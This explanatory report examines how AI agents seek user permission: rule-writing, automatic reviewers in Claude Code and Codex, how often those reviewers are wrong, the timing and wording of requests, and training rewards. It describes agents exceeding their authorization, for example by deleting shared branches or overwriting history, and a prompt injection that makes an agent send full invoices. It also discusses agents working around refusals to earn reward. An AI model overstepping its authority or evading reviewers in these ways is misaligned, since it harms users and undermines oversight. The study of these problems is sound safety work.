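The rule-writers chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Everyone then supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task.

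| | Approved each action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the group with the reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

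Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 unrequested actions in this group led to a permission request, and participants approved 133 of those requests. Only 15 actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Both actions that involved private information went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Ten participants chose "never" for this kind of action and 23 chose "ask". However, they couldn't have known which actions would come up that day, and "never" rules for the other kinds of action blocked 11 actions that the task required.

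The rule-writers approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, which is harder to explain. They had the highest approval rate of the three groups for all seven actions. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because they received fewer requests than the people asked to approve each action. Some of the gap may arise because the strictest participants had chosen "never" and so got no request. But even counting the actions those rules blocked, the rule-writers stopped fewer unrequested actions than the people without rules. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions, though Yan did not test this.

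Participants also went against their own stated preferences. Before the task, they had said how they wanted an assistant to treat some of the same actions. The rule-writers later approved 24 of the 56 permission prompts they received for unrequested actions that they had said an assistant should never take.

The study was a simulation in which nobody could lose money. Its categories were so broad that a single rule about spending covered both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass she didn't. Yan also recruited more than half of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. Among the 94 people in the original random sample, though, the gap was larger, at 25 points.

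The rules did not clearly save time either. The adjusted estimate was a saving of about 13 seconds, but the data are consistent with anything from a saving of 46 seconds to a loss of 21. The rules might save more time over a longer period, because people write them only once.

Yan suggests showing users examples of the requests they would receive before they choose "ask". An agent could also propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the agent could offer to send those without asking and continue to ask about messages to everyone else.

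### How Claude Code's automatic reviewer works

An automatic reviewer can judge actions that no rule anticipated. In auto mode, Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that change nothing, such as searching files, and actions that the user's narrow rules allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse with version control. Actions in both tiers normally run immediately. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

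The review has two stages. First, a model that has been instructed to block when in doubt answers yes or no without explaining its reasoning. If it flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons through the decision. In the version Anthropic describes, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own action.

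When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. Auto mode starts asking the user again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and it resumes once the user approves the action. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the reviewer blocked Claude when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

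*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that with auto mode, Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview in March. By late November, it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, except in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Sessions in those organizations start in manual mode, as do automated runs with no user present. In automated runs, Claude Code refuses anything that needs approval unless the developer has provided another way to approve it. Users can choose a different default, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

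### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's tests on employees' ordinary actions and on 52 real cases of overreach also show what each stage of the review contributes. A third test used 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

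The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of real overreach that gets through. If 1% of the actions that reach the reviewer are harmful, then for every 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 800 mistaken blocks and lets through about ten more harmful actions.

That is a good tradeoff if a missed action does little harm, since after a mistaken block the agent usually just has to try again. It is a bad one for deleting shared branches if a missed deletion does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistaken block. A developer could therefore make the first stage's decision final for the most destructive actions. The exact ratio is very uncertain, though, because there were only 52 real cases and the extra misses amount to about five actions.

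At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to be blocked 20 times by chance. A session with 20 blocks probably has some other problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer usually lacks information about the user's servers and services.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, with the limits described earlier. In the flagged sessions Anthropic examined, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, on a ten-point scale where deleting rows from a live database scores seven and leaking a company's entire source code scores ten.

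An independent test was much less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the 128 tasks of AmPermBench, which made the user's goal clear but left its limits vague, much like "clean up old branches". The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

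One reason was that 36.8% of the changes were edits to project files, which auto mode does not send to the reviewer. But even among the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer blocked only 29.7% of those that went too far, and it blocked 31.9% of those that were acceptable. On these tasks, a block was almost no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority.

Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and they note that their result doesn't contradict the 17% from ordinary use. Their result also fits Anthropic's account of the reviewer's mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a command that overwrites the project's history.

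Anthropic has changed the reviewer since that test. To permit a blocked action, a user must now name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch it would overwrite. Approval normally covers that action only once. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the reviewer with artificial attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. We can't infer from either change how the reviewer would now perform on AmPermBench.

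### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks only actions that would otherwise need approval, chiefly those that cross the sandbox boundary. In the sample of 10,000 actions, 720 crossed that boundary. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three, instead of asking about all 720.

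Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted. They used artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's ordinary work. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This shows that it seldom blocks requests users would approve, but not that its decisions are good, because users approve almost everything.

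The two companies disagree about what information a reviewer should receive. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant results from earlier actions. When Anthropic tried adding this material, its reviewer became worse at catching overreach, possibly because the agent's account influenced it. The extra context can also help by showing, for example, where the agent got the number of a job it is trying to cancel. The companies used different models and tests, so their results don't show which approach is better.

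Codex also stops working on the current request if OpenAI's reviewer denies three actions in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry goes through Auto-review again. In mid-2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless they turned Auto-review on.

### Choosing between running, asking and refusing

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a small model to choose between running an action, asking the user and refusing. The model should refuse when no user could reasonably authorize the action, and ask when the action is acceptable in principle but its purpose or target is unclear. Simpler reviewers, which only label actions as safe or unsafe, do not separate these two cases.

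The model assigns a probability to each choice. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates:

*q* = P(run) / (P(run) + P(ask))

The model runs the action if *q* is at least as high as a threshold that the developer sets, and asks the user otherwise. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for running, 30% for asking and 10% for refusing. Then *q* is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67, so the model runs the action at a threshold of 0.5 and asks at a threshold of 0.7. Changing the threshold never makes the model run an action it would have refused.

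On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry made the right choice 91.0% of the time. It asked the user about 5.05% of the actions it should have run, and ran 4.96% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, was right 72.7% of the time, and its rates for the same two errors were 13.5% and 14.8%. Safety Sentry had an advantage because Chen and colleagues had trained it on their own definitions of the three choices. Two language models supplied the initial labels, although the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

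Safety Sentry was right 85.4% of the time on an email service it had not been trained on, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.7. Safety Sentry's needless questions rose to 16.5%.

Even the lower rate of needless questions could cause fatigue if few actions called for a question. About a third of the test actions did. If only 1% had, the same error rates would have produced about 50 needless questions and fewer than ten useful ones per 1,000 actions.

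Chen and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a customer-support system. They minimized the sum of the rates of needless and missing questions, which gave the two errors equal weight. A developer who follows the cost rule would also consider the harm each missing question could cause.

### When a reviewer returns the decision to the user

In Yan's study, the automatic reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions, but when it asked the participants about them, they approved 46.1%. Protection therefore depends heavily on what happens after the reviewer flags an action, as well as on how accurately it flags them.

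Suppose two of the programmer's actions each week are harmful, and a reviewer misses 17% of such actions:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run each week |
|---|---|
| She answers every request and catches 13.6% | About 1.7 |
| The reviewer asks her about what it flags, and she approves 46% | About 1.1 |
| The reviewer blocks what it flags, and the agent finds a safe alternative | About 0.3 |

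These rates come from different people and tasks, so the totals are only a rough guide. The programmer might also be more careful if requests became rare and nearly all concerned something dangerous. Still, the comparison favours letting the agent look for a safer method before it asks her.

Blocking an action also has a downside, because the user may have wanted it. An automated reviewer can't give an approval that someone with authority has reserved for a person. In Claude Code, a rule that requires a permission request still triggers one in auto mode.

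### Whether a model can judge what the user wants

Wang, Li and Tian argue that only people can supply the intent behind an action. They point out that instructions are often vague and that some of the missing information exists only in the user's head. Even a better model could not determine whether the programmer meant the branches on the server if she never said so. They also argue that anything that can mislead an agent might also mislead the model that reviews it.

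They also cite their survey of 21 products, of which 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 14 let users write policies. By their count, none used a model to check whether an action matched the user's intent.

That count is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which does exactly that and which Anthropic had released as a preview in March 2026. OpenAI released Auto-review the following month. The survey was weak evidence anyway, since companies may have chosen approval prompts because they were easy to build.

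The argument about missing information is stronger, and the results on AmPermBench support it. But instead of answering a request every time, the user can supply her intent in advance by naming the branches in her instructions or writing a narrow rule. Safety Sentry could use written notes about a user's preferences. When such a note changed the right answer, Safety Sentry was correct 87.0% of the time with the note, compared with 56.5% for Opus 4.7.

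People's answers are also less dependable than Wang, Li and Tian suggest by calling humans the only "ground-truth oracle". Yan's participants often approved actions they had said an assistant should never take. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but an agent can learn very little about what a user wants from habitual approval.

Anthropic bases its case for auto mode on that habit, which its study of 1,053 testers illustrated. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes, and some customers in Vorwerck's article do. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and verifies each action when working on live systems. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic selected these accounts to promote the feature, so they don't show how common such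 checking is.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objected that protections that depend on a model's judgement are unpredictable by nature. He wanted agents to run in a sandbox that restricts files and internet access by fixed rules. Even after Anthropic published its results in August, he still wanted to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic's engineers partly agree. They write that any defence based on probabilities will sometimes fail, and they have put most of their effort into containment.

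The disagreement is therefore about actions that an agent sometimes needs to take outside a sandbox and that the user has not clearly authorized. Under Willison's approach, the agent would have no access to the shared server, so the programmer would delete the eleven branches herself. Auto mode would probably block the deletion, and the agent might then delete only her local branches. Wang, Li and Tian would have the agent ask her for permission.

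If she deletes shared branches once a month, doing it herself takes very little effort and is the safest choice. If her job involves deleting them every day, a permission request may be worth the interruption, provided it shows her whose branches they are.

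## Choosing the moment and the wording of the requests that remain

Suppose rules, a sandbox and an automatic reviewer leave the programmer with a few requests a week, including the one about the shared branches. The developer of her agent can still choose when each request appears and what information it includes, and both choices affect how well she answers.

### Waiting for a pause in the user's work

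People divide their work into steps, and an interruption between two steps bothers them less than one in the middle of a step. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where each step ended. They used the points most people agreed on to predict good and bad moments to interrupt. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarized videos and searched the web. Occasionally a full-screen news item appeared, and they had to choose a headline for it. In the editing task, a good moment came just after a correction and a bad one halfway through typing it.

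Students rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when interrupted at the bad moments than at the good ones. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them. As in the email experiment by Mark and colleagues, the harm was mostly to how people felt. The advantage of good moments over random ones was less certain, since only the feeling of time pressure was significantly lower.

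Bad timing can also make people answer badly. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, scanned people's brains while they did a memory task and responded to permission warnings. When a warning interrupted the task, activity fell in a brain region that helps people recall facts, and larger falls were associated with more disregarded warnings. When the warning came right after the task, activity was about the same as when people had only the warning to deal with. In an online experiment, people also heeded a browser warning more at less busy moments. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, an article from the researchers' university, lists the end of a video and the wait for a page to load as examples of such moments.

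Evidence from programming is more limited and concerns suggestions, which people can ignore without consequence. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered to improve their code, and recorded 229 offers over five days. The developers engaged with 52% of the offers that appeared just after they had committed code (saved a finished change to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of those made after they had rejected one of the assistant's edits. Timing may not explain all of this, because people who have just rejected an edit have another reason to dismiss the assistant.

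An agent can often hold a request until the user pauses. Nothing else in the programmer's task depends on deleting the branches, so that request could wait until she next commits code or returns to the agent's window. For requests that can't wait that long, Adamczyk and Bailey suggest looking for the best moment before a deadline.

### Asking about the goal early

Clarifying questions follow a different schedule, because an agent that guesses wrong builds more work on the guess with every step. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed necessary information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points, in more than 6,000 runs with four models. The effect of timing was clearest on a set of short tasks, each needing 6 to 20 actions. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

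| When the agent got the missing information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A late answer about the goal helped almost not at all here. Waiting did less harm when the agent lacked a data source, perhaps because it could find some of what it needed by exploring.

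In Gulati and colleagues' coding tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts the researchers' further claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Agents mostly failed a third set of tasks even with complete instructions, so those results are little help in judging when to ask.

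When models could choose whether and when to ask the user, they asked late or not at all. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results may be out of date.

The programmer's agent should therefore ask at the start whether "old branches" includes those on the server, because she has just typed the instruction and knows what she meant. A permission request for the deletion has to wait until the agent knows which branches it would delete, but her early answer may make that request unnecessary.

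### Checking in partway through a task

In a long task, an agent can show its work at intervals or only at the end. In a study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people used commercial agents and reviewed the results. When something looked wrong, they usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

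Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that schedules checks to minimize the total time. It uses the probability that each step is correct and the time it takes to check the work, find a mistake and redo steps. It works backwards from the end of the task to calculate the best next checkpoint from every position.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the user checks only at the end, and the agent must redo everything from its first mistake onward, it redoes 4.1 steps on average, assuming it makes no new mistakes while redoing them. Adding a check after step five reduces this to 2.6. If each step takes 20 seconds, the extra check saves about 30 seconds of repeated work, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than that. For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the extra check saves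 only about five seconds.

The researchers tested the model's schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. Intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

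Those conditions favoured frequent checking. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, and the simulated agent was less reliable than many current ones. The study didn't compare the schedule with any other way of spacing the checks. The model assumes that people find every mistake when they check, although in the earlier observations they failed to identify the mistake in one in five of 40 tasks.

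A checkpoint shows the user what the agent has already done, which is too late to prevent an irreversible deletion. Because the model measures only time, Zhou and colleagues propose exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's accuracy.

### When several agents need the same person

A programmer who runs four agents may find four questions waiting at once. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang model agents that each lack one piece of information and share one person who can answer their questions. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits. The person is free only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

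Searching becomes less promising with each failure, since the answer may not be in the records at all. If *r* is the probability that the records contain it, and *s* is the probability that one search finds it if they do, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability:

*rs*(1 − *s*)ᵏ / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *s*)ᵏ)

With *r* at 60% and *s* at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%.

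It might seem that an agent with other work to do can put off asking. The model shows that such an agent may do better to ask sooner. Suppose each period of delay costs 1, sending a question costs 1, answering it costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is free in half of all periods. The records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search settles whether they do. The expected costs are then:

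| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has no other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| Agent has one period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search for the answer itself, because that may save the person a question. An agent with other work left should ask, because searching first would delay that work, and if the person is free, the answer will arrive while the agent is working.

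Asking first has a lower penalty in the second case only because the agent can withdraw its question. If the person is busy, the agent searches the records and cancels the question if it finds the answer. Some interfaces make an agent stop searching once it has asked. Asking first would then have a penalty of 4, so the agent should search first, with a penalty of 3.60. Even when the agent can withdraw its question, asking first lowers the penalty by only 0.05 compared with searching first, and it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Someone who values uninterrupted time more than these figures assume might prefer the agent to search first.

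Sharing a person also affects whose question should come first. Suppose that the person is always free, and that three agents, A, B and C, have nothing left to do but get their answers:

| Agent | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, answering B first is better, with a total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. A will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free to help C. Scoring each agent's priority separately can't produce this reversal, because A and B are the same in both cases.

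Calculating the best plan for many agents takes too long, so Wang, Liu and Wang propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It adds up the penalty each task would incur if it had a person to itself, then adds the extra penalty from each pair of tasks sharing one person. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for answers, each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person they share is free half the time. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2.

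In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible plan, and 1.87% higher in the worst case. Its average cost was 18.2% lower than always asking the most urgent question first, 30.6% lower than asking in random order, and 28.7% lower than searching once and then asking. Accounting for the cost of sharing reduced the total by only about 1% with so few tasks, but by 12% with 48 tasks.

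The researchers also had a language model do purchasing tasks, with a script playing the person. When searches were expensive, the policy saved 11.2% compared with one that ignored the cost of sharing if the person was free a quarter of the time, but saved nothing if the person was always free. Each setting had only ten groups of tasks, and the savings varied widely.

When agents can only wait for the person, as they must for permission, the best order in the model is to answer first the request whose delay would do the most harm. An agent with other work should send its request early so that it can work while it waits. The software can avoid interrupting the person by putting the request in a queue for her to open at a natural pause.

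However, the model assumes every answer is correct and leaves out habituation. It also doesn't account for people who answer ten questions at once. A queue of ten similar permission requests might encourage the same habitual approval as ten separate interruptions.

### Requests that people can't judge

Good timing helps little if the user can't tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong et al.) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that lost, damaged or leaked files, or could have. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking and 31 involved an uninformative request, with a few reports in both groups. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% described losses that were at least partly permanent. The reports show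 ways that approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails, because people post about disasters and security flaws rather than uneventful sessions.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex asked to run a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it, and searched the result. The script's only effect was to change one word in one file, but Codex didn't say that in the request. Codex also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can edit.

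Software can't always predict a command's effects, but it can record them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. After the agent runs its commands, the user reviews a list of the changed files. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, and they interrupted the user less with it. YoloFS can't take back a password that an agent has read or restore branches on a remote server, so agents still need to ask before taking actions like these.

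### Showing the consequence of an action

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains the full invoices.

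The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction, stated that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor, and linked this to the relevant log entries. It left the user to decide whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

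Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it by consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The evidence that organizing the information this way saved time compared with the log was somewhat stronger. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

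The consequence interface took 17 seconds longer than the short description and raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%. By the cost rule, the extra time is worthwhile when the expected loss from an unchecked action, *pH*, is more than about 55 seconds of work. This threshold ignores the extra refusals of harmless requests. The deletion in the running example would qualify, since its expected loss was 5 units of 30 seconds, or 150 seconds, but a request to run `npm test` would not.

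Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident summary that is wrong. In a separate test, the software that tracked the agent's actions detected 89.2% of violations, and any violation it misses will also be missing from the summary. They also point out that an interface can appear safer just because it makes people refuse more requests. They expect habituation to become the main danger in ordinary use, where few requests are unsafe.

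### A bad request rewritten

Before deleting the branches, the programmer's agent might ask to run this:

`git branch -r | grep -v main | sed 's/origin\///' | xargs -n 1 git push origin --delete`

The command lists the branches on the server, leaves out any with "main" in the name, and deletes the rest. Even a programmer who can read it would not learn how many branches it will delete or whose they are. A better request would tell her:

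| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete 11 branches from the team's shared server. |
| Effect | Colleagues will no longer find these branches there. Four contain their work that is not in the main version. *Show names and owners.* |
| Undo | Possible only if somebody has a copy. The agent has not saved one. |
| Reason | You wrote "clean up old branches". You did not mention the server. |
| If you refuse | The server stays as it is. The agent will delete only the old branches on your laptop. |

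The buttons could read "Delete from server" and "Keep on server", with no option to stop future requests. The request could also look different from routine ones, since changing a warning's appearance slows habituation.

The software should fill in the action and its effect from Git's records, because an agent that has mistaken shared branches for private ones would repeat the mistake in its description. Quoting the user's words as the reason also gives the agent less room to argue for the action.

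The last two rows of the experiment's table support including the original instruction and the combined effect, but nobody has tested this exact layout. The other lines are based on the cost rule. The programmer needs to know whether she can undo the deletion so that she can judge the harm, *H*. She also needs to know what happens if she refuses, so that she can judge the value she would lose, *V*. An agent that has to state that it hasn't saved a copy may also decide to save one first.

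### Approving a plan or approving each step

An agent can also describe the whole job and ask for approval once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that asks the user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code. The user can accept, reject or comment on the plan, so the programmer could reply "only the branches on my laptop" before the agent acts.

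Plans suit decisions about the goal, which are easiest to correct early, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. For the programmer's job, one plan could replace the separate requests to read the file, run the tests and install a named package.

But a plan leaves out details the agent learns only while working. The steps "delete old branches" and "install the package" don't specify which branches will match or what the package's code will do. If a step fails, the agent may try something that isn't in the plan. It may also carry out an approved step incorrectly. In the observations by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and what it did. One agent reported choosing July 4th as a travel date when the screen showed July 9th.

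An approved plan should therefore have limits that software can check. The programmer's plan could allow changes inside the project and deletions on her laptop. It could require a new request before the agent changes anything on the server, installs a different package or contacts a new address. The new request should show what has changed since she approved the plan, so she doesn't have to reread the whole plan.

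To catch the invoice leak reliably, a person or a program has to compare the contents of `report.csv` with the user's original restriction just before the agent sends the file. Approving the plan or each step separately isn't enough, because "Send the auditor a summary" is a sensible plan and sending `report.csv` to the auditor looks like a sensible step. When Hossain and colleagues let their tracking software block such actions automatically, one agent did something unauthorized in six of 120 malicious test runs, down from 52. It also finished slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 of 120 instead of 104.

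## Writing a training reward that charges for interruptions

Even a clear permission request helps only if the agent makes it. A developer who wants the agent to decide when to make discretionary requests needs a training reward that scores a useful request above silence and a needless one below it. The exact numbers matter because several published rewards would, if applied to permission requests, encourage the agent to delete the eleven branches without asking.

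### The parts of the reward

The reward has to score the result of the task, penalize harmful and unauthorized actions, credit escalations that were needed and charge for avoidable ones. In the units of the running example, where 1 is the cost of a 30-second interruption, it could look like this:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes the task as the user wanted | +10 |
| A harmful action runs | −1,000 |
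| An unauthorized action runs, even if it does no harm | −50 |
| The agent asks about an action the user ought to refuse | +10 |
| The agent asks about a harmless action when no rule requires it | −1 |
| The agent makes a required request | 0 |

Unauthorized actions need their own penalty because many of them do no visible damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded what the user had authorized in 19.2% of test runs. In matched pairs of tasks, they did so about as often when the action had no directly harmful consequence (20.8%) as when it had one (17.9%). Agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't, though the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

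The credit for a needed request helps because approvers miss so much. If the user catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the harm follows about six needed requests in seven anyway, and without a credit those attempts score the same as if the agent had never asked. But the credit also changes when asking pays. If *b* is the credit and *c* the charge for an avoidable request, asking scores better than acting when:

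*p* > *c* / (*dH* + *b* + *c*)

With *H* at 1,000, *d* at 13.6% and *c* at 1, asking breaks even at a 0.73% chance of harm with no credit, 0.68% with a credit of 10, and 0.37% with a credit of 136. A large credit therefore makes the agent ask much more often than the cost rule justifies. It also gives the agent a reason to propose a dangerous deletion just to ask about it. To prevent this, the developer can decide before each training run which decisions need a person, and credit each one only once.

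The reward does not charge for required requests, since the agent isn't allowed to skip them. But the agent could still earn more by skipping them. Suppose the user refuses one required request in five and a finished task is worth 10. Asking earns 8 on average, while acting without asking earns 10 minus any penalty.

The incentive is stronger after a refusal, because the agent earns nothing if it stops and 10 if it finds another way to do the same thing. If the grader detects a fraction *m* of such workarounds, the penalty must exceed 10/*m*. The penalty of 50 in the table is enough only if the grader detects more than one workaround in five. If it detects one in ten, the penalty must exceed 100. The same penalty should apply when the agent never asked, so that it can't avoid the penalty by not asking.

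The penalty can also vary from one request to another. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a study of interruption budgets, subtracts a penalty based on the number of questions and on how demanding and how justified each one is.

### HiL-Bench and the price of an irrelevant question

Nearly all the published rewards of this kind train agents to ask clarifying questions, and the results may not carry over to permission requests, where a refusal can stop the agent from finishing its task. The simulated users in these experiments also tend to answer correctly and never get tired.

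HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, consists of 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five "blockers", which are gaps the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. A blocker may be a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or a contradiction. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being given a definition of quick. The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies the answer if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

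Agents discover most blockers only while working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written instructions.

The benchmark's measure of asking, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

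An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. The average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is only 14.5% because Ask-F1 stays close to the lower number. The best model on the published leaderboard, GPT-5.5, had an Ask-F1 of 53% and solved 29% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

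Ask-F1 gives one number at the end of a task, which is too little feedback for efficient training. Trinh and colleagues therefore trained on a simpler reward. Each relevant question earns 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated one loses 0.1. At the end, the agent also earns the fraction of blockers it asked about. If *q* is the chance that a question is relevant, the per-question part is worth:

0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*)

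This is positive when *q* is above 25%. The coverage part lowers that threshold further. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds another 0.25, so the threshold drops to about 15%.

The reward can also rank agents differently from Ask-F1, as these examples with four blockers show:

| Relevant questions | Irrelevant questions | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
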